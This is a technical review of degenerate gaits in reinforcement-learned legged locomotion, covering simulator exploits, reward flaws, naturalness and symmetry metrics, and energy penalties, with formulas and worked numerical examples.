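# Motion Imitation, Naturalness Penalties and Symmetry Constraints as Remedies for Degenerate Gaits in Learned Locomotion

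## Degenerate gaits and the idea of constraining behaviour

In learned locomotion, a field of robotics and computer animation, a program learns by trial and error how to move a legged body, instead of using a gait written by an engineer. The body may be a robot or an animated character, but nearly all the trial and error happens in a physics simulator, software that computes how a jointed body moves under gravity, ground contact and its own motors. Training on real robots is slow, and the robots break. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that training needs tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real biped. That figure already looks high, because Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, had two humanoid models walking after 14 minutes' worth of samples. Even so, an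 average run included about 440 falls, and they too worked in a simulator.

The program receives a numerical score for its movement and learns to raise that score. Quite often it does so with a movement nobody wanted, such as a humanoid skipping sideways. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a quadruped that travels by vibrating its feet. One response is to repair the simulator. Another is to leave the simulator as it is and constrain the movement by penalising energy use or jerkiness, requiring left-right symmetry, or having the program imitate recorded people and animals.

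### Reinforcement learning for a simulated body

The controller is trained by reinforcement learning. At each short time step it receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the body. For the humanoid in *DeepMimic*, by Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), the list has 197 entries, mostly the position, rotation and velocity of each body part relative to the pelvis. The policy, a neural network in current work, maps the state to a probability distribution over actions. The controller samples its action from this distribution, which lets it try new actions during training. The simulator then computes the next state, and a formula written by the designer scores the step with a single number, the reward.

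What training maximizes is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is just below 1. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found 0.97 helpful for simple walking tasks. At that value, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one. The widely used policy-gradient methods run the policy many times and compute each action's advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus the average return expected from that state. They then make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The calculation uses nothing else, so training neither favours nor discourages any feature of the movement that does not change the reward.

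Some policies output joint torques directly. More often now the action is a set of desired joint angles, the PD targets, and a simple feedback controller turns each one into torque. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) gives the usual formula:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

q is the joint's current angle and q̇ its velocity. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like a damper. With the gains Bohlinger and Peters chose, k_p = 60 and k_d = 3, a resting joint 0.1 radian short of its target gets a torque of 6 newton-metres. If the same joint is already moving toward the target at 2 radians per second, the two terms cancel and the torque is zero.

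The feedback controller usually runs faster than the policy. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, the policy issues new targets 50 times a second while the physics advances 200 times a second, so each target holds for four physics steps. At each step, the controller recomputes the torque, the software clips it to what the joint can deliver, and the simulator computes contacts and motion. After the fourth step, the policy reads the new state and issues new targets.

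Several of the remedies also need motion capture, a recording of how points on a living body move through space, from which software reconstructs a sequence of poses. The recording contains no torques, so a policy imitating it must still learn what the motors should do. The recorded body also never quite matches the simulated one. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, fitted a dog's movements to a four-legged robot by solving for robot poses that bring the feet and hips close to the dog's while staying near a default posture. This step, called retargeting, can produce physically impossible motion. In the retargeted human recordings that Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) used in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, bodies floated or sank into the floor.

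### Two kinds of degenerate gait

A degenerate gait is a way of moving that earns high reward but isn't what the designer wanted. Some rely on an error in the simulator, while others are physically valid and result from a flawed reward. This distinction is older than current methods. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of both kinds from researchers who bred virtual creatures by selecting the highest scorers.

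In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved block-bodied creatures in a swimming simulator that used a crude method to calculate motion from one time step to the next. The method's errors grew when parts moved fast, so creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy from the errors and swam very quickly. A later simulator, for soft robots made of cells, saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection then favoured bodies of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected the collision. The corrective force pushed them back up, and the robots drifted along by vibrating. In both cases the researchers patched the software. For the soft robots, they added more damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

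A patch of that sort would not have helped with Sims's walkers. He scored creatures on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and instead of legs he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. Real towers fall too, so Sims had to change the test, letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Changing the score is not always so effective. A successor project by Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity, which some creatures maximized by being tall and standing still. The next version scored how far the initially lowest block rose from the ground. The winners were then long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air, scoring almost ten times better.

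Legal exploits persist despite better tools. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) trained a robot with a body of hinged slabs and reports two of them. The robot made a frog-like twisting hop when the reward for heading dominated, and rocked on the spot when the reward for spin dominated.

The two kinds differ in whether the gait would still earn its reward in a perfect simulator, but this is not always easy to judge. A stamping run may be physically possible and still get part of its speed from the way the software handles hard impacts.

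### The humanoids of 2017

The best-known early examples in deep reinforcement learning come from an experiment that aimed at something else. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, wanted to know whether varied terrain could replace careful reward design. They trained a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a quadruped and a humanoid with 21 actuated dimensions on randomly generated courses of hurdles, gaps and walls. At each step the humanoid received

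r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

where v_x is forward speed, v_max a cap that they usually set at 4 metres per second, v_y sideways speed, y the distance from the middle of the track and u the vector of motor commands. The constant at the end rewards not having fallen. At 4 metres per second the first term contributes 4 and the speed penalty subtracts 0.08. The arms do not appear in the formula except through the effort of moving them, and neither does any comparison of left with right.

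The idea worked well for the simpler bodies. The planar walker learned to clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and separate training runs agreed with one another. The humanoid was "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification", and the researchers found its gaits entertaining but unsatisfactory to look at. Runs with identical settings and different random seeds produced quite different movement. Some of these differences went with lower reward, which suggests that training had got stuck. The differences that did not affect reward matter more here, because when two gaits earn the same reward, a better optimizer would not reliably find the one the designer likes. Every terrain also yielded several good-looking runners, so the reward allowed good-looking gaits but did not require them. The reward already included a penalty on effort, so adding a regularizer (a penalty or constraint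 that favours some behaviours among those that solve the task) was not enough at that strength.

Merel and colleagues, at the same laboratory in the same year, described the movement that comes from simple rewards as "non-humanlike and overly stereotyped". They trained two policies for a humanoid with 56 actuated dimensions, using the same reward for running forward. The policy trained from randomized starting poses learned a sideways skip, while the one trained from motion-capture poses learned an awkward but recognizably more natural run. They call the effect dramatic and reliable, but their evidence is pictures and video, without a measure of naturalness. A year later, in *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues listed asymmetry and needless limb motion as common results of rewarding forward progress alone, and judged that penalties on effort or impact often brought only modest improvement.

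Seo and colleagues report that by 2025 designers had often responded to degenerate gaits with humanoid rewards of more than twenty terms. With their own recipe, fewer than ten terms can produce robust walking on rough ground after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. The recipe is still not quite as simple as the rewards of 2017, because its terms also keep the torso upright, the feet parallel, the joints near a default pose and the commands smooth, and it adds constraints outside the reward.

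### Repairing the simulator or constraining behaviour

The obvious remedy for gaits that rely on a simulator error is to correct the simulator. Bao and colleagues trace the errors to several sources. Simulators tend to treat motors as perfect sources of torque, without delay or saturation. They also approximate contact and friction and give the policy noise-free measurements, and the numerical solver adds artefacts of its own. Engineers can fit the simulator's parameters to data from the real robot, or train a network to predict the remaining discrepancy. They can also use domain randomization, which varies friction, mass and delay from episode to episode so that a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. Fitting is laborious and misses effects that the model does not contain, while very wide randomization makes policies overly cautious. Bao and colleagues conclude that greater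 fidelity alone rarely closes the gap between simulation and reality. Nor can it remove legal gaits, such as the falling of Sims's towers, which do not depend on simulator errors.

Constraining behaviour can address both kinds of degenerate gait, but a constraint on appearance removes a simulator exploit only if the exploit shows up in the poses, joint speeds or symmetry being constrained. Such a constraint can catch buzzing feet, but it misses an ordinary-looking step that gets slightly too much push from the ground or works only because the simulated motor responds instantly.

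*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this is a practical concern. It trained humanoid policies to follow 14 recorded motions and counted an attempt as a failure if the average body position was ever more than half a metre from the recording. In the simulator they had trained in, the policies succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time. In MuJoCo, which none of them had trained in, success was 50 percent for policies from IsaacGym, 12 percent for those from Genesis and under 4 percent for those from IsaacSim. Training in all three at once raised it to about 56 percent. None of these policies were trained with randomized physical parameters, and a failure to transfer does not prove that a policy was exploiting a bug, since it may only have fitted closely to one simulator's contacts and timing. Either way, the policies' success in matching the recordings depended on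 physics specific to the simulator they had trained in.

### Where a constraint can act

Designers most often constrain behaviour through the reward. To the task reward, which specifies what to achieve, they add a style reward, hand-written or learned from data, which specifies how to move. Because the two are summed, a policy can still violate the style constraint wherever the gain in task reward exceeds the style penalty. In the humanoid reward used by Heess and colleagues, one extra metre per second below the speed cap offsets the penalty on roughly 50 units of squared motor command.

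A constraint can also go into the policy's loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes when it adjusts the network. There it acts directly on the network's outputs rather than through the rewards of simulated episodes. For example, a loss term can penalize any difference between the policy's action in a mirrored state and the mirror image of its action in the original state.

Restricting the action space is stricter than adding a penalty, because the policy cannot offset a violation with reward earned elsewhere. Seo and colleagues bound each joint's target by the distance from its default position to its mechanical limit. The 2020 dog-imitating robot filters out rapid changes in its targets. Such restrictions may also exclude useful actions, and Seo and colleagues advise dropping their bounds if the robot cannot produce enough torque.

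Behaviour can also be constrained through the training data. Merel's starting poses changed the gait without altering the reward. Bohlinger and Peters mirror each step of stored experience with probability one half, so that what the policy learns for one leg it also learns for the other. Ending an episode early works partly through the data. If a run stops as soon as the torso touches the ground, the policy gathers little experience of crawling, and it also loses all the reward that would have followed.

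Finally, the designer can penalize distance from another policy that already moves acceptably. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The algorithm of Heess and colleagues already contained a KL penalty, but it compared the policy with its own previous version. That limits the size of each update, but the policy can still drift arbitrarily far over training because the point of comparison moves with it. Penalizing distance from a fixed reference policy discourages this drift throughout training.

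Three questions apply to any remedy, wherever it is applied. The first is whether it removes simulator exploits, legal but unwanted gaits, or only the visible symptoms of either. The second is how much it reduces speed or accuracy, lengthens training, or rules out useful movements along with the bad ones. The third is what new choices it requires. Somebody has to set the weight of a penalty, pick the recordings or decide which policy should be the reference, and each choice is another specification that training may satisfy to the letter without producing the intended behaviour, as Krcah's poles satisfied his corrected score for jumping.

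## How the naturalness of a gait is measured

Merel and colleagues had only pictures and video to show that one gait was more natural than another. Comparing remedies requires quantitative measures, but researchers use "natural" in at least four senses: a gait may resemble recorded motion of people or animals, use energy economically, be symmetric and regular from stride to stride, or look natural to people who watch it. Evaluations often mix these senses. For example, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, judge the plausibility of simulated walking by human joint angles, ground forces, left-right symmetry and consistency between strides.

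The four senses can disagree. Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, simulated a robot the size of a toy poodle with a motorized spine and compared five ways of controlling that spine, including keeping it locked and copying measurements of real dogs. They showed 49 people videos of three gaits side by side and asked which looked most and least natural. The real-dog pattern came last, though the researchers had expected it to win, and it used the most energy. Viewers preferred a periodic pattern tuned by optimization, while the locked spine used the least energy and came third. The pattern that was best therefore depended on whether the measure was resemblance to recordings, energy use or human judgement. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the dog data, which came from beagles, did not suit a robot with a different size and weight distribution, and that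 viewers could not tell how big the robot was.

### Energy, symmetry, smoothness and foot contact

The usual measure of economy is the cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

CoT = P / (m g v)

Cost of transport is P / (mgv), where P is average power, m the body's mass, g gravitational acceleration and v forward speed. A 12 kg robot using 120 W of positive power at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of 120 / (12 × 9.81 × 1), or about 1.02. It uses roughly as much energy to travel one metre as it would need to lift itself one metre.

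Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, add up only positive power, the power that the motors put into the movement (joint torque times joint velocity, wherever the product is above zero), and divide by weight times distance. A motor that keeps a bent knee from moving draws current but does no mechanical work, so figures based on electrical power are not comparable with figures based on joint work. Comparisons between gaits also mean little unless the speeds match, because the same policy in the paper's experiments scored 2.86 at 0.2 m/s and 1.10 at 0.5 m/s.

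For symmetry, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, compare how far the left and right joints of a pair bend in each direction:

SI = 2(|φ_max,L − φ_max,R| + |φ_min,L − φ_min,R|) / (sum of the four human extremes)

φ_max and φ_min are the largest and smallest angles in a stride, and the denominator adds the sizes of the same four angles in people. Zero means equal ranges. Suppose human knees move between 5 and 60 degrees, so that the denominator is 130. A robot whose knees differ by 10 degrees in maximum bend scores 20/130, or 0.15. At a joint that people move only 5 degrees either way, the denominator is 20 and the same difference scores 1.0. An average over joints can therefore depend mostly on the ones that hardly move.

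The index also does not measure timing. Ding and colleagues instead compare the angles of paired legs at every instant, which suits legs that should move together. In walking, the legs are half a stride apart, so one leg's angle curve must first be shifted by half a stride.

Smoothness measures use derivatives of position. Jerk, the third derivative, is the rate of change of acceleration, and for a given amplitude it grows with the cube of frequency. A foot that swings 0.3 m to either side of its midpoint once a second has a peak jerk of about 74 m/s³. A foot that vibrates 1 mm to either side 20 times a second has a peak jerk of about 1,980 m/s³. Jerk is therefore well suited to detecting vibrating feet, provided the recording has enough frames per second to capture the vibration.

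A related measure uses the policy's output. Müller, Serifi and colleagues (2026), in *ReActor*, penalize both the change in action and the change in that change:

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² and ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖²

These measures describe the commands, and the body may move differently. A soft joint controller can turn jittery commands into smooth movement, while a foot can chatter against the ground even when the command is constant.

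Foot skating is the share of time a foot slides while it should be planted. The definition in Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human2Humanoid*, is

FS = (1 / (T·F)) Σ [foot height < 2.5 mm] · [horizontal foot speed > 0.30 m/s]

with the sum over T frames and F feet, and each bracket equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A foot sliding at 0.29 m/s scores zero, and so does one skimming 3 mm above the floor. Because the denominator counts all frames, a body that spends more time in the air also gets a lower score. Müller and colleagues avoid the speed threshold by averaging foot velocity over the periods when the feet in the recording are on the ground. Low skating does not imply a usable motion either. Of the four methods that Huang and colleagues compared for converting human motion to a robot, the one with the least skating, 1.4 percent, also had the lowest success rate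 when a policy tried to follow the result, 32.7 percent.

### Distance from recorded motion

The most direct measure of resemblance is the average distance between each joint's position and its position in the recording. Measuring positions relative to the pelvis leaves out the movement of the whole body through space. *World2Motion* (2026) does this over 22 joints, although there the comparison is between a generated motion and the motion recovered from a generated video, with no recording involved. A frame-by-frame comparison punishes a good walk that runs slightly late. Dynamic time warping removes this penalty by first pairing up the frames of the two sequences, in order but with repeats allowed, so that the total error is as small as possible. The error is then

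E = (1/|A|) Σ_{(s,t) in A} (1/J) Σ_k ‖p_k(s) − p̂_k(t)‖

where A is the set of paired frames, J the number of joints, and p_k and p̂_k the positions of joint k in the two sequences. *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024) examines two variants of this warping for comparing robots with people, and its survey asks viewers whether the robot looks fake or natural, choppy or smooth. The price of warping is that tempo largely drops out. A walk at half speed, passing through the same poses, has an error of nearly zero.

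When there is no single recording to match, researchers compare whole collections of motion. They convert each clip to a list of features, usually with a neural network, and summarize each collection by its mean μ and covariance Σ. The squared Fréchet distance between the recorded collection r and the generated collection g is

D² = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

For a single feature, this distance reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose recorded steps average 0.6 m in length with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A body that always steps 0.5 m with the left foot and 0.7 m with the right has the same mean and standard deviation, so its distance is zero even though it limps. Real features describe more than one step, which makes this coincidence unlikely, but a match between two collections never guarantees that any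 individual motion is good. *PP-Motion* (2025) rejects the distance for judging single actions for this reason.

The measure also treats the recordings as the ideal. *HuBE* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2025) states this premise openly. The premise fails in a case from *Skeleton2Stage* (2026), where the training data for a dance generator came from pose-estimation software that introduces jitter. Fine-tuning the generator with a stronger reward against freezing improved both Fréchet distances, from 76.2 to 73.7 and from 33.4 to 29.4, but worsened a measure of implausible foot contact from 1.93 to 2.54. The training data scored 17.3 on that measure, so moving closer to the data could well mean picking up their jitter.

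Biomechanics offers a finer comparison, curve by curve. Over one stride, each joint traces a curve of angle, of moment (the torque at the joint) and of power (moment times angular velocity). Pearson's correlation r measures whether a robot's curve and a human's rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_k − x̄)² · Σ(y_k − ȳ)²)

The score is 1 for identical shapes and about 0 for unrelated ones. Size does not affect the score, so a knee that bends a tenth as far as a human knee, with the same timing, still scores 1.

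### A humanoid and 22 people at 28 speeds

Feng and colleagues combined several of these measures in the most detailed comparison of a learned humanoid gait with human walking. The human data came from an existing database of 22 able-bodied adults walking on a treadmill at speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s, in steps of 0.05 m/s. The robot was a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, running its manufacturer's controller, which was trained with reinforcement and imitation learning. It walked on level ground at each speed for at least 25 seconds while the researchers recorded joint angles, velocities and estimated torques 200 times a second. They rescaled the strides at each speed to a common duration, averaged them, and divided moments and powers by body mass.

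Their composite index has four ingredients. SI is the asymmetry index above, averaged over six pairs of leg joints. A is the corresponding left-right difference in the work that joints put in and absorb. R is the similarity of the curves, a weighted average of correlations: 0.5 for angle, 0.3 for moment and 0.2 for power. D is the relative difference between the robot's joint work and the human's. Multiplied out, the index is

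C = 0.25·SI + 0.025·A + 0.25·(1 − R) + 0.025·D

and lower is better. It falls as the robot speeds up.

| Measure | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI, robot (people) | 0.83 (0.81) | 0.83 (0.63) | 0.68 (0.49) |
| A, robot (people) | 3.37 (0.31) | 0.99 (0.14) | 0.25 (0.14) |
| R | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| D | 3.08 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The robot's leg movement would look roughly human to a viewer, but the robot powered it differently. The hips and knees moved most like human ones, with angle correlations typically above 0.8 at most speeds. Agreement was weaker for moments and powers, and weakest at the subtalar joint, which tilts the foot sideways. At low speeds the robot's ankle lost much of the peak that marks a human stride. People do positive work mainly at the hip and ankle and little at the knee, whereas the robot's knees did far more positive work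 than human knees at every speed and its ankles far less.

The gap between the robot and people in work symmetry is largest at low speeds, and at 0.5 m/s the robot's asymmetry is more than ten times the human figure. Feng and colleagues write that the same is true of joint-range symmetry, but there the robot and people are almost level at 0.5 m/s and further apart at the higher speeds. The human joint-range values of 0.49 to 0.81 are also surprisingly high for healthy adults whose hips and knees scored near zero, probably because the measure divides by small numbers at joints that barely move. If people are compared with themselves, so that R is 1 and D is 0, they still score about 0.21 on the composite index at 0.5 m/s and 0.13 at 1.5 m/s, so some of the robot's improvement with speed also occurs in the human data.

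The study's design has other limits. It covers one robot and one proprietary controller, so the asymmetry cannot be traced to a particular reward or training method. The people walked on a treadmill because nobody can hold exactly 1.0 m/s on open ground, while the robot walked on open ground because it drifted sideways, which made a treadmill unsafe. Without motion capture, the researchers inferred the robot's stride phases from sudden changes in ankle angle. They also chose the weights themselves, including the division by ten that keeps the two work terms small. Matching the speeds did not quite match the effort, because the G1 is 1.27 m tall and the adults averaged 1.70 m. If leg length scales with height, and walking speed with the square root of leg length, the robot at 1.0 m/s corresponds to a person at about 1.16 m/s.

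### Blind ratings and how well measures predict them

Viewers can recognize a robot by its metal shell, so its body must be hidden for them to rate its movement fairly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, converted 500 five-second clips of humanoid robots and 500 of people to the same plain digital body, shuffled them and asked 30 people to rate each from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human-like). They then dropped five raters whose scores did not fit with the others, so the agreement among the remaining 25 somewhat overstates the agreement among all 30.

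Walking scored an average of 3.92 for people and 2.61 for real robots. The gap was wider for running, at 3.73 versus 1.47, and widest for jumping, at 4.43 versus 1.20. Simulated clips scored higher than clips of real robots, but the simulated clips were replays of human recordings fitted to a robot, so their higher scores are weak evidence about policies trained in simulation. The pose-estimation software was built for human video and may have made the robots' movement look more or less natural than it was.

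Smaller studies also hid which method had produced a motion, but they showed the robot itself. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people rated renderings of a G1 gesturing along with speech. They gave human recordings transferred to the robot 2.67 out of 5 for human-likeness, and motion from the generator under test 3.45. Either the transfer spoiled the recordings or motion made for the robot suits it better. In both cases, a measure of closeness to the transferred recordings would have reversed the raters' ranking. In *PAMoR* (2026), twelve raters scored the naturalness of emotional humanoid motion at around 3 out of 5 or above. Such scores are hard to compare between studies. *Reality Check* (2026) found that ratings of the same gestures depended partly on the avatar performing them, although the differences between motions mattered much more.

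Simple automatic measures predict human judgement poorly. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) tested how often a measure correctly identifies which of two motions people prefer, where guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. A measure of whether the feet penetrate the floor was correct 54 percent of the time, and a physical foot-contact score, which relates the acceleration of the body's centre of mass to ground contact, was correct 65 percent of the time. Fréchet distance did not match people's preferences between groups of motions, but a critic network trained on human choices did.

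Using large vision-language models to rate naturalness has given mixed results. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked three versions of a quadruped video generator in the same order as human raters, for naturalness and two other qualities. Li and colleagues found that such models predict the scores of individual humanoid clips poorly, and that a small network trained on those scores does better. The results are compatible, since ordering three averages is much easier than scoring one clip.

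Even a perfect predictor of human ratings would miss some degenerate gaits. *PP-Motion* notes a large gap between the motions that people consider feasible and those that are physically feasible. For example, viewers cannot see when the simulated ground pushes with slightly too much force.

### Degenerate gaits that score well

Each measure can be tested on three unwanted gaits: standing still when commanded to walk, hopping on both feet together, and gliding smoothly on feet that slip. The results below follow from the formulas.

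| Measure | Standing still | Two-footed hop | Smooth glide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | Undefined at zero speed | Usually poor | Excellent |
| Left-right symmetry | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| Jerk, action change | Perfect | Poor at landing | Excellent |
| Foot skating | Perfect | Perfect if the feet land cleanly | Poor above the speed threshold |
| Pose error after warping | Poor against a recorded walk | Poor | Excellent if the legs mimic a walk |
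| Fréchet distance | Poor | Poor | Good if the features omit foot contact |
| Curve correlation | Undefined | Poor | Excellent for angles if the legs make a tiny copy of a walk |

The glide is the hardest degenerate gait to detect. Cost of transport counts only the energy the motors use, so a gait looks more efficient if the simulator mistakenly creates energy, as it did for Sims's swimming creatures. Pose error relative to the pelvis cannot distinguish a walk from a moonwalk with the same leg movements. Measuring foot skating detects the glide, but a robot that never moves also gets a perfect score.

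Even a combination of measures can favor an unnatural gait. Suppose a robot slides along at the commanded speed with every joint locked and its legs side by side. In the index of Feng and colleagues, its SI and A are both zero. R is strictly undefined because the robot's curves are flat. If a flat curve counts as zero correlation, that term contributes 0.25, and the missing joint work adds 0.025. The total of 0.275 is lower, and therefore better, than the real G1's score at all five speeds in their published table, where its best is 0.294. The index was never meant for such a case, and any viewer would reject the gait at once. Human raters are also less likely to favor stillness. In the ratings collected by Li and colleagues, real robots that were standing still averaged 1.97, below robots that were walking.

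### Measures that become training targets

A measure is informative partly because nobody has optimized for it. Among gaits trained without a jerk penalty, low jerk may well go with good walking, since both depend on controlled foot placement. Once jerk is in the reward, training favours any change that lowers it, including shorter steps or no steps. Jerk keeps falling, but it becomes a less reliable sign of good walking. Measures with a threshold are particularly easy to exploit. If the foot-skating formula above were the penalty, a policy could avoid it by slowing the slide to 0.29 m/s or lifting the soles by 3 mm.

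For this reason, a policy's score on a measure it was trained to optimize mostly shows that the optimizer worked. Ding and colleagues penalized differences between the joint angles of paired legs, then reported an error that includes the same differences. The error was about 0.2 with the penalty and 0.4 without it. Cost of transport also fell, which is better evidence of an improved gait because their reward contained no energy term. Using a measure to choose the best of many finished policies weakens it as evidence in the same way, though more slowly.

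Feng and colleagues propose their symmetry indices both as training targets and as a way to choose policies for deployment, and Li and colleagues suggest using their rating predictor as a reward. The predictor was trained on clips of people and existing robots. A policy trained to maximize its score may move in ways unlike anything in those clips, so no human ratings would support the score. People could rate the new policy's motion blind, but this is slow. Rating the original thousand clips took more than 500 hours.

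## Energy penalties

Penalizing energy use is a way to encourage a natural gait without having to describe one. Movement takes a large share of an animal's energy, so natural selection should favour efficient gaits. Hoyt and Taylor (1981) used energy measurements to argue that horses change gait as they speed up because each gait is efficient only within a certain range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, found a similar pattern when they ran pre-programmed gaits on a simulated Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at around 0.9 m/s, and bouncing on all four feet at higher speeds.

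If animal gaits use close to the least energy possible for animal bodies, and a robot's body is similar enough, a policy trained to save energy should arrive at those gaits without motion recordings or a footfall schedule. An energy penalty should also discourage vibrating feet and flailing arms, which use energy without moving the body forward. Whether this works depends on how the reward measures and weights energy, and on whether training finds the lowest-energy gait.

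### Ways of counting effort

Designers use several formulas. With τ_j for the torque at joint j, q̇_j for its angular velocity and v for forward speed, the usual ones are

squared torque: Σ τ_j²

absolute power: Σ |τ_j q̇_j|

positive power: Σ max(τ_j q̇_j, 0)

net power: Σ τ_j q̇_j

energy per metre: Σ |τ_j q̇_j| / v

Squared torque is roughly proportional to the heat in the motor windings, so unlike the other formulas, it penalizes holding a crouch. Absolute power penalizes braking a joint as much as driving it, while positive power penalizes only driving. Net power subtracts braking power from driving power, as if braking recharged the battery. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses an early version of the energy penalty that takes the absolute value after summing over motors, so the penalty is zero if one motor drives with 50 W while another brakes with 50 W.

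These formulas can rank different gaits as best. Consider one leg motor in three invented gaits. In a springy crouch at 1 m/s, the motor exerts 30 N·m at 1 rad/s, driving the joint half the time and braking it the other half. In the other two gaits it always drives the joint, exerting 10 N·m at 2.4 rad/s in a light walk at 1 m/s and 20 N·m at 2 rad/s in a run at 2 m/s.

| Penalty | Springy crouch | Light walk | Run | Cheapest |
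|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared torque (N²m²) | 900 | 100 | 400 | Light walk |
| Absolute power (W) | 30 | 24 | 40 | Light walk |
| Positive power (W) | 15 | 24 | 40 | Springy crouch |
| Net power (W) | 0 | 24 | 40 | Springy crouch |
| Energy per metre (J/m) | 30 | 24 | 20 | Run |

### When standing still earns more than walking

The easiest way to save energy is not to move. Suppose the reward at each step is

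r = exp(−(v* − v)² / 0.25) − wP

where v* is the commanded speed, v the actual speed, P the mechanical power and w the penalty weight. For a command of 1 m/s, a robot that walks at exactly that speed earns 1 − wP. A robot that stands motionless uses no mechanical power and earns exp(−4), or about 0.018. Standing still therefore earns more whenever

w > (1 − 0.018) / P ≈ 0.98 / P

For a robot that walks on 120 W, the limit is about 0.0082. The policy could also walk slightly slower than commanded, but that raises the limit only to 1.05/P if power is proportional to speed. At that limit, the best walking speed is 0.86 m/s.

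Training can get stuck at a standstill with much smaller weights. The tracking reward is almost flat there, with a slope of 8·exp(−4), or 0.147 per m/s. If power is proportional to speed, creeping forward reduces the total reward when w exceeds 0.147/P, which is 0.0012 for the same robot. Between 0.0012 and 0.0082, walking earns more than standing still, but creeping forward earns less.

The limit on the penalty weight also depends on the commanded speed. If the robot uses 120 joules per metre at every speed, the limit is 0.0033 at 0.1 m/s, 0.0105 at 0.5 m/s, 0.0082 at 1 m/s and 0.0042 at 2 m/s. With a penalty weight of 0.006, the best policy walks when the commanded speed is 0.5 or 1 m/s and stands still or nearly still when it is 0.1 or 2 m/s.

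Penalty weights below the limit can still reduce speed-tracking accuracy. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a heavier penalty cut power use by more than 30 percent in simulation at 1.5 m/s but made speed tracking slightly worse.

### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

Fu and colleagues chose a reward that leaves a wide margin against standing still:

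r = −20|v_x − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 Σ τ_j q̇_j + 20v*

Here v_x and v_y are forward and sideways speed and ω is the turning rate. A motionless robot earns zero. A robot walking straight at the commanded speed earns 20v* − 0.04P, which is positive if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. The tracking term is linear, so equal increases in speed earn equal reward, from a standstill up to the commanded speed. Even so, the simulated A1 learned to stand still about 500 iterations into a run of 15,000, and only then began to move.

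The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with the same weights and on gently uneven ground. They compared the results with those of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the forces on the feet for a prescribed gait.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 J | 87.0 J |
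| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 J | 77.2 J |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 J | 93.9 J |

The real A1 reproduced the footfall sequences without further training. The energy comparison somewhat favors the learned policies, since the planner did not optimize for energy. Fu and colleagues also compared the gaits with those of animals by Froude number (speed squared divided by the product of gravity and hip height). The robot's values of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110 are very close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. But the researchers chose the three speeds, so the match does not show that the robot would change gait where a sheep does.

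In this experiment, all three policies tapped their feet at high frequency when trained without the energy term. Adding it reduced torque, foot slip and joint speed during training, although the reward did not include them. Even with the energy term, all ten runs on perfectly flat ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits. A single policy trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and the researchers had to start its training by having it imitate the three specialist policies.

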